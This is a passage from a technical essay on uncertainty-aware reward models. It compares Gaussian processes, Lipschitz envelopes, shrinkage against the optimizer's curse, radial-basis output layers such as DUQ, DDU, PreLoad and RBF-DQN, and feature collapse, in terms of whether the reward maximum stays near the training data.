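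One way to fix this is to make the uncertainty grow faster than the mean. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), the same three researchers trace the problem to the finite number of ReLU features, which makes the variance grow only with the square of the distance. They add a Gaussian process that corresponds to infinitely many ReLU units whose kinks are spread over the whole input space. Its variance is negligible near the origin, where they assume the data lie, and grows with the cube of the distance. The network's mean prediction stays the same, and the classifier's confidence provably becomes uniform far from the data.

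With this addition, a reward model's lower confidence bound would eventually fall for any positive multiplier, because the standard deviation grows as the distance to the power 1.5. The bound's maximum may still be some distance from the data. In the example with mean 4x and variance 0.2x², the only observation is at x = 1. Adding a variance of x³/3 and using a multiplier of 2 puts the bound's maximum at about x = 5.1, though the mean itself still has no maximum.

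Another option is to subtract a multiple of the variance instead of the standard deviation. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive such a penalty from a game in which an adversary may shift the reward distribution downwards but is penalized for the size of the shift, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and weighted by β. If the model's uncertainty is Gaussian, the worst case is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. They use the same β as in the reinforcement learning objective, which removes one setting to tune, though they note that the two coefficients have different roles and could differ.

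With a linear head, a variance penalty produces a maximum because the variance grows quadratically and the mean only linearly. For β = 0.5, the score in the single-observation example is 4x − 0.2x², which peaks at x = 10. With 100 observations at x = 1, the peak moves to x = 1,000, so the penalty guarantees a maximum but does not keep it near the data. Hahami and colleagues stress that the penalty is useful only if the variance tracks the model's real uncertainty.

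### Lipschitz bounds on the score

Limits on the score's slope offer a different form of caution, one that needs no prior. If the true reward has Lipschitz constant L and the observed rewards rᵢ contain no noise, then the reward at any input x lies between two envelopes, which Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues (2021), in *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces*, state for reinforcement learning:

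upper(x) = minᵢ (rᵢ + L·d(x, xᵢ))

lower(x) = maxᵢ (rᵢ − L·d(x, xᵢ))

Here d is the distance between two inputs. As x moves away from all the data, the upper envelope rises without limit and the lower envelope falls without limit. The lower envelope peaks exactly at the data point with the highest reward, because its value at any other input is reduced by distance or based on a lower reward.

A network that fits the data and has a Lipschitz constant of at most L can follow any path between the envelopes that stays within that limit. For network A's data and L = 5, the envelopes at x = 10 are −32 and 48. The network's score of 32 satisfies the constraint but is far above every reward in the data. If the true reward also has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, the network's error at distance d from a data point is at most 2Ld. The constraint therefore limits overestimation in proportion to distance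 from the data, but it doesn't make the network return to a default.

The guarantee also requires a valid L, which the data alone cannot provide. The steepest slope between network A's three data points is 5, but the true reward 6x − x² has a slope of −14 at x = 10. Its value there is −40, below the lower limit of −32 that L = 5 gives. With L = 14, the envelopes at x = 10 are −104 and 120, a range that contains the true value but is too wide to be very useful.

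For some rewards, no finite L is valid. Gottesman and colleagues show that the value of a situation often jumps in control problems where an agent is rewarded for reaching a goal, because a tiny change in position can add an extra step to the route. They tested an existing learning algorithm on a simulated swimmer in a current, with different numbers in place of the true, infinite constant. The algorithm earned the most reward with a constant near 1. It explored too much with larger constants and too little with smaller ones. Their alternative constant is computed only from pairs of inputs at least a chosen distance apart, so it stays finite for any bounded function on a bounded domain.

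If the optimiser may choose any input, maximising the lower envelope just returns the training example with the highest reward, whatever the value of L. The envelope becomes useful when that example is not an option, as when a language model has to answer a new prompt. Suppose one candidate is at distance 1 from a training example with reward 8, and another is at distance 0.2 from an example with reward 6. With L = 1 their lower limits are 7 and 5.8, so the first is better, but with L = 5 they are 3 and 5, so the second is better.

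Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues, in *A Cautious Approach to Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea to plan sequences of actions. Their data are single steps, each with a starting state, an action, a reward and the resulting state. They assume that the environment is deterministic and that they know upper limits on the Lipschitz constants of its reward and transition functions. To evaluate a plan, the algorithm links recorded steps into a chain, adds up their rewards and subtracts a penalty proportional to any gap between the end of one step and the start of the next. The result is a guaranteed lower limit on the plan's real return, and the algorithm finds the chain with the highest limit by solving a shortest-path problem.

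They tested their cautious algorithm on a simulated robot that has to reach a high-reward area on the far side of a puddle. Rewards in the puddle are very negative. With data from the whole area, both their algorithm and a standard method, fitted Q iteration with randomised decision trees, drove the robot around the puddle. They then removed the data with highly negative rewards. The standard method now sent the robot straight through the puddle, because it treated the area without data as similar to the good ground nearby. The cautious algorithm still went around. This was one small benchmark, but it isolates the effect of the missing data well.

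The drawback is that the estimate is pessimistic. Fonteneau and colleagues found the guaranteed return in the puddle test rather conservative. If small differences between states can grow at each step, the penalty for a gap increases exponentially with the number of steps remaining. For example, if differences can double at each step and the reward's Lipschitz constant is 1, the penalty for a gap with ten steps remaining is 1,023 times the gap's length. Plans whose steps match closely can still have good guarantees.

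*Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, by the same group, states the general aim of finding the actions with the best worst-case return over every environment compatible with the data and the Lipschitz constants. The Gaussian process instead uses a prior to assign probabilities to these possibilities, so it can recommend an input slightly beyond the data when the likely gain is large enough, but its recommendations are only as good as the prior.

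### The optimizer's curse

Noise is also a problem for any method that picks the highest score. The lower Lipschitz envelope, for example, peaks at the highest observed reward, which may come from a lucky rating rather than the best response. This effect is called the optimizer's curse. When several options have unbiased estimates, the true value of the one with the highest estimate is on average lower than that estimate.

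The essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with options that all have a true value of 0 and estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. With three options, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 too high, and with thirty it is about 2 too high. A reward maximum is the highest estimate among an enormous number of options, but their errors are not independent, because similar inputs tend to have similar errors.

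The optimizer's curse weakens when one option is clearly better than the others. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting their 2006 paper, give the average disappointment for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. It is 0.85 standard deviations of the error when the values are identical, 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, so the curse weakens much more slowly than that paper reported.

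The Bayesian remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior and choose the option with the highest posterior mean. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that this removes the average disappointment if the prior is correct. Given the data, the expected true value of every option equals its posterior mean. The data determine which option has the highest posterior mean, so the equality holds for the chosen option too. Averaged over all possible datasets, the difference between the chosen option's true value and its predicted value is therefore zero.

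The same argument applies to a Gaussian process. If the true reward is a random draw from the prior, and the noise has the assumed distribution, the expected true reward at the maximum of the posterior mean equals the predicted reward there. This holds however many inputs the optimiser searches. The true reward can still be lower or higher than predicted, but these errors average to zero.

*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) gives a numerical example, credited to Senn, in which the true effects of drug compounds have mean 0 and variance 1, and each measurement has a noise variance of 4. If the highest measured effect is y, that compound's expected true effect is y/5, however many compounds were in the trial. For example, a measured effect of 5 gives an expected true effect of 1.

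Shrinking estimates towards a prior does little to prevent disappointment if the prior is too wide or its centre is too high. If the analyst believes that the true effects have a variance of 9, the posterior mean for a measurement of 5 is 3.46, which is 2.46 too high on average. If the analyst has the right variance but believes that the mean effect is 3, the posterior mean is 3.4.

A very wide prior is not neutral when the analyst selects which results to study, as Rasines and Young (2020) explain in *Bayesian Selective Inference*. Suppose the analyst estimates a quantity only when its measurement is positive. If the true value is small, such measurements tend to be too high. A wide prior hardly corrects them, because it implies that the true value is probably large and that no correction is needed. The choice of prior therefore matters more after selection than before it.

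Shrinkage can even cause the overestimate, as *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows with a model of refugee resettlement. A refugee's outcome is bx at both locations, A and B, where x is a personal characteristic with mean 0 and b is a positive constant. Nearly all past refugees went to B, so the data cannot show whether x matters everywhere or only at B. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on zero, splits the effect evenly between these two possibilities and predicts bx/2 at A and bx at B.

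An optimiser that uses this model sends everyone with a negative x to A. For a refugee with x = −1, the model predicts an outcome of −b/2 at A, but the true outcome is −b. The predicted average outcome is too high by about 0.2b, even though the model is very accurate on data like the past data. A model retrained on a fresh sample makes nearly the same error, so comparing the two models does not reveal it. In a more realistic simulation, where no assignment of refugees could improve employment, Bastani and colleagues found that standard methods still estimated gains of around 60%.

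They also give a case in which the highest predicted reward lies among the data, but the true reward there is 0. The true reward rises in a straight line from 0 at t = 0 to 10 at t = 0.99, then drops to 0 at t = 1. A straight line through the origin fits evenly spread data closely and predicts its highest reward, 9.95, at t = 1. Keeping the maximum near the data prevents errors caused by distance from the data, but not errors caused by a model too simple for the data.

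An analyst can estimate the prior from past results when there are many comparable ones. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) do this for randomised experiments at Meta, where teams tend to launch the changes with the largest measured effects. Their method also adjusts the shrinkage for each experiment, to reduce the harm when the prior does not fit that experiment.

The *AISC team report* on soft optimisation argues that the actions a learned reward scores highest usually lie away from the regions where designers have much data, so the optimiser's choice depends heavily on the prior. Abram Demski makes the related point in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) that experience can correct an error that recurs often, but offers little protection against extreme values that have rarely come up.

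Far from the data, a Gaussian process's prediction approaches the prior mean, so any error in this default becomes an almost equal error in the prediction. In the example with rewards −2 and −1 and a default of 0, the maximum was near x = 2.8, with a predicted reward of 0.02. Suppose the kernel is right but the correct prior mean is −5, because most unfamiliar inputs are bad. Then the expected true reward at that maximum is about −4.3. With a default of −5, the maximum would have stayed between the two data points or close to them, and its predicted reward would have been right on average.

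## Outputs based on distance to learned centres

A radial-basis output layer uses a small number of bumps, whereas a Gaussian process uses one for each training input. The bumps lie in a space of learned features or in a small action space, and training sets the positions of their centres. If the bumps fade with distance, the output returns to a default far from every centre. High scores then stay near the data only if the centres are near the data.

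### Early radial-basis outputs

*Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) names LeNet-5 as the first deep network with a radial-basis output. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) introduced it in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* to read handwritten characters. LeNet-5 turned each image into 84 features. Each of its ten output units computed the squared distance between those features and a prototype for one digit, and the network predicted the digit whose prototype was closest.

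Researchers soon switched to a linear layer followed by softmax. According to *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020), radial-basis outputs were hard to train because their gradients saturated and their centres were unstable. Suppose an output is K = exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance to the correct centre and σ is the length scale, and training minimises (1 − K)². The gradient with respect to d has K as a factor. At ten length scales from the centre, K is about 2 × 10⁻²², so an example that starts there has almost no effect on the weights and stays where it is. The centres are unstable because they and the features change at the same time, so updating either makes the other out of date.

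Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are vulnerable to these inputs because they behave too much like linear functions. If so, a radial-basis network should be less confident when an attack succeeds. They tested this on handwritten digits, changing each pixel by 0.25 in whichever direction increased the classifier's loss.

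| Classifier | Errors on altered digits | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no hidden layers | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout (a piecewise-linear network) | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Radial-basis, no hidden layers | 55.4% | 1.2% |

On unaltered test digits, the radial-basis network's average confidence was 60.6%, so its confidence fell sharply on the images that fooled it. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested the classifiers on 10,000 images of random noise, counting an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The error rate was 98.35% for the maxout network, 59.8% for the shallow softmax classifier and 0% for the radial-basis network.

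These results are mainly of historical interest, because the radial-basis network was too simple to be a good classifier. Its units compared raw pixels with fixed templates, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that such units do not tolerate any significant transformation of the image. They also tried deep versions, but every model that resisted the attack had a high error on its training data. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* later added a threshold for rejecting inputs to deep versions, which made them resistant to several attacks but slightly worse at classification.

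### One kernel value per class

Van Amersfoort and colleagues solved the training problems well enough for deep radial-basis networks to match softmax classifiers on small image datasets. They call their method deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ).

A feature map f first turns the input x into a list of features, 512 of them in the network for CIFAR-10. For each class c, a learned matrix W_c converts the features into n new numbers, and the output layer compares these with the class's centre e_c:

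K_c(x) = exp(−|W_c f(x) − e_c|² / 2nσ²)

Because of the division by n, the kernel value depends on the average squared difference per coordinate. With a separate matrix for each class, the model can ignore features that do not matter to that class. The length scale σ was set to 0.1 for both main image datasets, so a difference of 0.1 in every coordinate gives a kernel value of 0.61, a difference of 0.3 gives 0.011, and a difference of 0.5 gives 0.000004. The model predicts the class with the highest kernel value and uses that value as its measure of certainty.

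The loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, one class against the rest:

loss = −Σ [y_c log K_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − K_c)]

Here y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For the correct class, the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves the squared distance divided by 2nσ². The gradient therefore grows with distance instead of vanishing, which solves the saturation problem. For a wrong class, the loss pushes nearby features away from the centre and has almost no effect on distant ones.

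Gradient descent adjusts the feature map and the matrices, but not the centres. Instead, the algorithm keeps a running count N_c and a running sum m_c for each class, and updates them after every batch of training examples:

N_c ← γN_c + (1 − γ) × (number of examples of class c in the batch)

m_c ← γm_c + (1 − γ) × (sum of W_c f(x) over those examples)

Each new centre is m_c/N_c, a moving average of converted training features. With γ between 0.99 and 0.999, a single batch moves it only slightly. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also penalise large weights, because otherwise the centres keep drifting apart.

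If an input's converted features are at least a distance D from every centre, every kernel value is at most exp(−D²/2nσ²), so all the values tend to zero as D grows. Unlike softmax probabilities, which always sum to 1, DUQ's values have no fixed sum, so all ten can be near zero, which amounts to predicting that the input belongs to none of the classes.

An input far from the data can still have features close to a centre. In the last linear region of a ReLU feature map, where the features along a ray are αu + v, the kernel value K_c tends to zero as α grows unless W_c u = 0. If every unit that responds to the direction of the ray is off, u is zero and K_c stays constant along the rest of the ray. The features may also pass close to a centre before the ray reaches its last linear region. DUQ's training therefore includes a gradient penalty meant to keep the features sensitive to changes in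 the input.

The same layer could produce a reward with a chosen default r₀:

r(x) = r₀ + Σ a_c K_c(x)

Let A be the sum of the positive weights a_c, and let r* be the highest score of any training input. If r* is above r₀, every maximiser has a kernel value of at least (r* − r₀)/A for some centre. With ten centres, weights of 1 and r* − r₀ = 0.9, this minimum is 0.09, so the maximiser's converted features are within 2.2 length scales of a centre in root-mean-square difference per coordinate. DUQ's loss gathers each class's training features around that class's centre, so this region is close to the data in feature space. As with a Gaussian process that uses a kernel on learned features, the bound does not show that the input itself is realistic.

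### Accuracy and training trouble

Without the gradient penalty, DUQ matched the 92.4% accuracy of a comparable softmax network on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. On CIFAR-10, DUQ reached 94.2% without the penalty, and the softmax network reached 94.1%. The penalty reduced DUQ's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 93.2%.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well the kernel values separate familiar from unfamiliar images. This is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher certainty than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they trained on clothing and used handwritten digits as the unfamiliar images, DUQ scored 0.955 and a single softmax network 0.843. When they trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and used house numbers as the unfamiliar images, DUQ scored 0.927 and softmax 0.906. Without the gradient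 penalty, DUQ scored 0.861 on the second pair, so the radial-basis layer alone did worse than softmax.

For an optimiser, the distribution of the kernel values matters more than the comparison of averages. Most CIFAR-10 test images had values very close to 1, while the values for the house-number images were spread evenly over the whole range. Many unfamiliar images therefore received intermediate or high values, and a search for the highest score would favour those images.

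At test time, DUQ took 25% longer than a softmax network and was about four times faster than an ensemble of five networks. During training, the gradient penalty increased the time for one pass through CIFAR-10 from 27 to 103 seconds.

DUQ was harder to train on larger datasets. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, left it out of their CIFAR-100 comparison because its one-against-rest loss did not converge. Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, also failed at first to train a good DUQ model on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. They suspected the gradient penalty and replaced it with spectral normalization, which rescales each weight matrix to limit how much it stretches its input. They then trained the output layer on top of a pretrained feature map and, after careful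 tuning, trained the whole network together.

Full training raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 and house numbers from 0.836 with the pretrained feature map to 0.887. But the reported spread was ±0.063, about four times that of the method Mukhoti and colleagues had proposed. Kotelevskii and colleagues found that DUQ needed a careful balance between the length scale, the centres' momentum γ and the learning rate. A reward model trained on varied text would probably need many centres, so it may face the same difficulties.

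DUQ also has trouble telling an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one. A digit halfway between a 3 and an 8 may lie between the two centres and get a low kernel value for both, as a picture of a shoe would. Van Amersfoort and colleagues say that training can place the centres of easily confused classes close together, but they have no formal way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

### Gaussians fitted after training

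Mukhoti and colleagues' alternative, deep deterministic uncertainty or DDU, keeps the ordinary softmax layer. They train a classifier in the usual way, apart from spectral normalization and small changes to the architecture. They then pass the training set through the finished network once and compute the mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c of each class's features. The resulting density at a feature vector z is

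q(z) = Σ π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c)

where π_c is the share of training examples in class c and N is the Gaussian density. A low density marks an input as unfamiliar. If the density is high, the entropy of the softmax probabilities shows whether the input is ambiguous. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes DDU as considerably easier to implement than DUQ.

Mukhoti and colleagues tested whether the density separates unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones. They started with 20 labelled digits and used each method to repeatedly choose five more to label from a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. A method that selects ambiguous digits as if they were unfamiliar wastes labels, because nobody can classify those digits reliably. Test accuracy reached 70% with 240 labels when digits were chosen by low density, but never exceeded about 50% when they were chosen by softmax entropy.

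DDU computes density as a separate number and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so an image far from the training data can still get a confident prediction. If a developer fitted Gaussians to the features of a reward model, its reward could still rise without limit unless the developer added an explicit penalty for low density.

For a linear head, one can calculate the effect of such a penalty exactly. Suppose a single Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ describes the features, and the optimiser maximises

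w·z + b + λ log q(z)

The logarithm of a Gaussian density falls with the square of the distance, while the reward grows only linearly, so there is a maximum at z = μ + Σw/λ. If s is the standard deviation of the predicted reward over the training data, the maximum is s/λ standard deviations from the mean, and its predicted reward is s²/λ above average. For s = 2 and λ = 1, the maximum is 2 standard deviations out, with a predicted reward 4 above average. With the same s and λ = 0.1, it is 20 standard deviations out, with a predicted reward 40 above average that probably has little relation to the true reward.

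More data make the estimate of Σ more accurate but do not systematically shrink the penalty, so the maximum stays at about the same distance. With the variance penalty on a Bayesian linear head, by contrast, more data moved the maximum further out.

The penalty must use the logarithm of the density because the density itself is practically zero at both 10 and 20 standard deviations. A penalty proportional to the loss of density therefore soon stops growing, and a rising reward overtakes it. A developer could instead reject every input whose density is below a threshold. The reward maximum must then lie in the accepted region, but a linear reward will peak at that region's edge, among the least familiar inputs the rule allows.

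Any such penalty also depends on how well the Gaussians fit. Reward data have no classes to fit separate Gaussians to, and a single Gaussian fitted to two separate clusters has its highest density in the empty space between them. The fit can be poor even with classes. Kotelevskii and colleagues plotted ImageNet features and found much more irregular shapes than for CIFAR-100. They suggest this is why their more flexible density estimate did better than DDU on ImageNet. In a small two-class example, DDU's scores also became very rough when they reduced the training set from 2,000 points to 200.

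The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that methods such as DUQ and DDU do not represent multi-modal uncertainty, where several distinct explanations fit the data. For example, if the better responses in a dataset are always the longer ones, the data fit both a preference for quality and a preference for length. A long, poor response may still have features of high density, so density may not reveal the uncertainty about its reward.

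### An extra class for remote inputs

A classifier can also have an additional output that stands for everything outside the known classes. If its score is an ordinary weighted sum of features, another class can still overtake it far from the data. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, solve this by squaring the features. For k known classes and features φ(x), the extra class has the score

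Σ vⱼ φⱼ(x)² + b

where every weight vⱼ is positive. The known classes keep their usual linear scores. When the features grow, their squares grow faster, so the extra class eventually dominates. Rashid and colleagues prove that the probability of a known class then cannot tend to 1 along any ray. For ReLU networks, they also prove that the extra class becomes the most probable one for almost every direction, under a condition on the network's linear regions.

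This method, called PreLoad, requires examples of unfamiliar inputs. The researchers trained the network to assign 300,000 miscellaneous images to the extra class. To test inputs far from the training data, they multiplied random noise by 10,000. They set each detector's threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, and counted how many unfamiliar ones also passed.

| Detector, trained on CIFAR-10 | Scaled noise | Noise moved in a random direction | Average over realistic and noise test sets |
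|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 100.0% | 99.7% | 51.1% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20.0% | 40.0% | 5.7% |
| PreLoad | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% |
| DDU | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

The extra class was reliable on remote noise only with squared features. On the other test sets, the two extra-class methods did about equally well, so their success there probably came from training on unfamiliar images. The last column is not an even comparison, because DDU had no such images and Rashid and colleagues fitted its Gaussians to the features of their standard network.

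An extra class could give a reward model a default reward. Suppose a network predicts ratings from 1 to 5 as five classes, and the developer adds a sixth class with a reward of 2. The expected reward tends to 2 as the probability of the sixth class approaches 1. This resembles the mixture in the minimax argument for classifiers, with the sixth class's probability as an estimate of how likely an input is to lie outside the training domain.

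But the return to the default may begin too far from the training data. For example, suppose a network has a single feature g that is about 1 in the training data, and its scores are 3g for a rating of 5, 0 for each of the other ratings, and 0.1g² − 5 for the extra class. The expected reward is about 4.6 at g = 1 and keeps rising until about g = 15, where it is almost exactly 5. The extra class becomes more probable than a rating of 5 only beyond g = 31.6. The expected reward therefore peaks at about 15 times the typical feature value, unless training on unfamiliar inputs has raised the extra class's score in between.

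Normalisation layers also weaken the guarantee. Rashid and colleagues note that layer normalisation already prevents the confidence from tending to 1, but it also bounds the squared features. In a transformer that normalises its features just before the head, the extra class therefore has no term that grows until it dominates. Its score on inputs far from the training data depends on what the network learned from the examples of unfamiliar inputs.

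### A layer built for maximisation

*Deep Radial-Basis Value Functions for Continuous Control* (Asadi, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) presents a radial-basis layer designed to make the maximum of a learned function easy to find. The function is the value Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, uses the highest value over all actions both to choose an action and to compute its training targets. When actions are continuous, such as the forces at a robot's joints, an ordinary network may have many local maxima, and searching for the best one is slow and unreliable.

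In their design, a deep network takes the state and outputs N centres aᵢ(s) in the space of actions, each with a value vᵢ(s). The value of an action is a weighted average:

Q(s, a) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(s), with wᵢ = exp(−β|a − aᵢ(s)|) / Σⱼ exp(−β|a − aⱼ(s)|)

A larger β gives the nearest centre more weight. Because the weights sum to 1, Q cannot exceed the largest of the values vᵢ.

Their theorem applies when this normalised layer uses the exponential of minus the distance as its kernel and the set of actions is closed and bounded. With one-dimensional actions, the maximum of Q over all actions equals its highest value at any centre. In more dimensions, an action between the centres may have a higher value than every centre, but the gap shrinks exponentially as β grows. The result may not hold for other kernels or without normalisation.

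In the one-dimensional proof, as an action moves right between two neighbouring centres, all the centres on its left lose weight relative to those on its right, while the relative weights within each group stay the same. Q is therefore a blend of two fixed averages, one for each group, and shifts steadily from the first to the second, so it is highest at one of the two neighbouring centres. In more dimensions, Q is at most the largest vᵢ. At the centre with that value, the other weights are exponentially small if β is large, so Q is close to vᵢ.

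The algorithm can therefore check the N centres instead of searching the whole space. Asadi and colleagues added the layer to DQN, a form of Q-learning for discrete actions, and called the result RBF-DQN. On six simulated control tasks, with 20 runs each, it clearly outperformed two earlier methods that make Q easier to maximise by restricting how it can depend on the action. It was also better than or competitive with three leading actor-critic methods, which train a separate network to choose actions. It worked reasonably well with as few as five centres.

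The best values of β were between 0.25 and 2, which are too small for the theorem to explain this success. Suppose there are 100 centres, as in most of the experiments, and the other 99 are one unit from the best one. At β = 2, the inequality in the proof allows a gap of up to 93% of the difference between the highest and lowest centre values. The actual gap may be much smaller. Larger values of β tighten the guarantee, but they made the learned function too local and reduced performance.

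In *Value-Based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Robotic Manipulation*, Rammohan, Yu and colleagues (2021) tested RBF-DQN on five simulated robot-arm tasks that give a reward only on completion. RBF-DQN needed about a third as many episodes as competing methods. Some ways of reusing past experience made its training unstable. The researchers also said they were working to reduce its overestimation of values.

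The main limitation for a reward model is that normalisation removes the default. The table compares the weighted average with the unnormalised sum of the same bumps for β = 2 and two centres, one at 0 with value 1 and one at 2 with value 5.

| Action | Normalised | Not normalised |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 4.93 | 5.02 |
| 1,000 | 4.93 | 0.00 |

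Beyond the outermost centre, moving further away shrinks every bump by the same factor, which the normalisation cancels, so the action 1,000 has exactly the same value as the action 2. Both are maximisers, so a maximiser can be far from every centre, even though the theorem guarantees that some centre has the highest value. In several dimensions, the value far out in a direction u approaches an average of the centres' values, with centre i weighted in proportion to exp(β u·aᵢ). For large β, this is close to the value of the centre furthest in that direction. RBF-DQN's limits on actions prevent very remote choices, but a reward model's inputs may not be limited as tightly.

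The centres also need not be data points. Training sets them to reduce the loss, and a centre far from all the training actions hardly affects that loss. Suppose the network in the table adds a third centre at 8 with value 20. Its predictions between 0 and 1 hardly change, and its prediction at 2 changes by about 0.0001. If all the training actions are at 0, 1 and 2, the fit hardly changes, but the maximum is now at 8.

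An agent that learns by trial and error would soon try the action 8 and discover its true value, but a reward model trained on a fixed dataset gets no such correction. Limiting the distance between actions and centres would not be enough, because an ordinary deep network computes the centres and their values from the state. In a reward model for a language model, the prompt would serve as the state, so an unfamiliar prompt could produce a centre with any value.

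Removing the normalisation would restore a default of zero. Fixing the centres at training examples, or at averages like DUQ's, would keep the bumps near the data. The maximisation theorem would then no longer apply, so the optimiser would have to search for the maximum.

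## Keeping distances intact inside the network

A head that returns to a default keeps the reward maximum near the data in feature space. The maximum is guaranteed to be near the data in input space only if the feature map φ preserves distances. Suppose some L₁ > 0 satisfies |φ(x) − φ(x′)| ≥ L₁|x − x′| for all inputs x and x′. Then an input whose features lie within D of a training example's features lies within D/L₁ of that example. Ordinary training does not ensure that such an L₁ exists.

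### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same features. Training on labels encourages it, because representing differences that do not help predict the labels does not reduce the loss. A classifier trained to recognise dogs can reduce its loss by giving all dogs the same features, whatever the breed or background.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues, who developed DUQ, illustrate this with two input variables, x₁ and x₂, both drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is the sign of x₁, occasionally flipped by noise, so the best classifier uses only x₁. In the test input (1, 1000), the second variable is 1,000 standard deviations from the training mean. A feature map that keeps only x₁ gives this input the same features as (1, 0), an ordinary input. Any head must therefore give both inputs the same prediction and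 uncertainty.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what x₂ represents. If it is a medical measurement, a doctor would want to know about such an abnormal value. If it is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, the model is right to ignore it. The training data are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them whether the model should ignore x₂.

An input whose features match those of a training example gets the same score as that example. Changing a variable that the reward model ignores completely therefore doesn't directly raise the score, but it doesn't lower it either. If an extreme x₂ makes even a slightly better x₁ possible, the optimiser will choose it. Suppose engineers train a network to predict the strength of materials, using only samples of low toxicity. The network need not represent toxicity, so a search for the strongest material may select a highly toxic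 one whose features resemble those of the best samples.

If the network shrinks an input direction almost to nothing but doesn't remove it, the optimiser can still raise the reward by moving far along that direction. Suppose the only feature is x₁ + 0.001x₂, and the reward rises with it. In the training data, x₂ is typically about 1 in size, so it changes the feature by only about 0.001 and hardly affects the fit. Starting from (1, 0), the optimiser can raise the feature from 1 to 2 by raising x₂ to 1,000. Many training inputs have features near 2, so a distance-aware head would assign this input little uncertainty.

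### A training objective that favours collapse

In deep kernel learning, a Gaussian process takes learned features as its inputs, and training adjusts the feature map and the kernel together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, argue that this objective itself favours collapse. For a prior mean of 0, it is

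log p(y) = −½ log|K + τ²I| − ½ yᵀ(K + τ²I)⁻¹y + constant

where K contains the kernel values between the features of the training inputs, and |K + τ²I| is a determinant. The second term measures how well the model fits the labels. The first is a complexity penalty, which shrinks as the features become more alike.

For two training inputs with a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and similarity ρ, the determinant is 1.01² − ρ². It is 1.02 if the features are far apart and 0.02 if they coincide, so merging the features raises the first term from −0.01 to 1.95. If the noise variance also shrinks towards zero, the gain grows without limit, though in practice the network's limited capacity keeps it finite.

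The labels still limit this process. Once training has found the best overall scale for the kernel and the noise, the second term equals −N/2 for N training examples, whatever the features. But the best scale depends on how well the model fits the labels, and that scale appears in the first term. Merging two inputs with different labels is therefore penalized, while merging inputs with the same label generally is not.

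The argument is also about training inputs, since the objective does not include unfamiliar ones. But a feature map that merges varied training inputs discards what distinguishes them, so it may also merge unfamiliar inputs that differ in the same ways. In a two-dimensional example with two clusters of data, an unconstrained network squeezed the plane onto a line, placing a point from an unrelated area on top of one cluster.

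The 2021 paper proposes deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), which constrains the feature map to prevent this. To test the constraint, the researchers trained two deep-kernel methods on CIFAR-10 and used images of house numbers as the unfamiliar data.

| Method | AUROC, constrained | AUROC, unconstrained | Accuracy, constrained | Accuracy, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 0.959 | 0.498 | 95.7% | 93.6% |
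| GPDNN | 0.958 | 0.876 | 95.6% | 93.7% |

Without the constraint, SV-DKL was no better than chance at recognising unfamiliar images, although its accuracy was only about two points lower. But the constrained versions used a wide residual network, while the unconstrained ones used VGG-19, which has no residual connections. An ordinary wide residual network with a softmax head scored 0.932 in the same work, so the architecture may explain much of the difference. Liu and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and found that the constraint had almost no effect on this pair of datasets.

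### Penalising the gradient

The gradient penalty in DUQ's training loss has this form:

λ (|∇ₓ Σ K_c(x)|² − 1)²

Here ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input, K_c(x) is the kernel value for class c, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the gradient has length 1 and grows when the sum of the kernel values changes too little or too much with the input.

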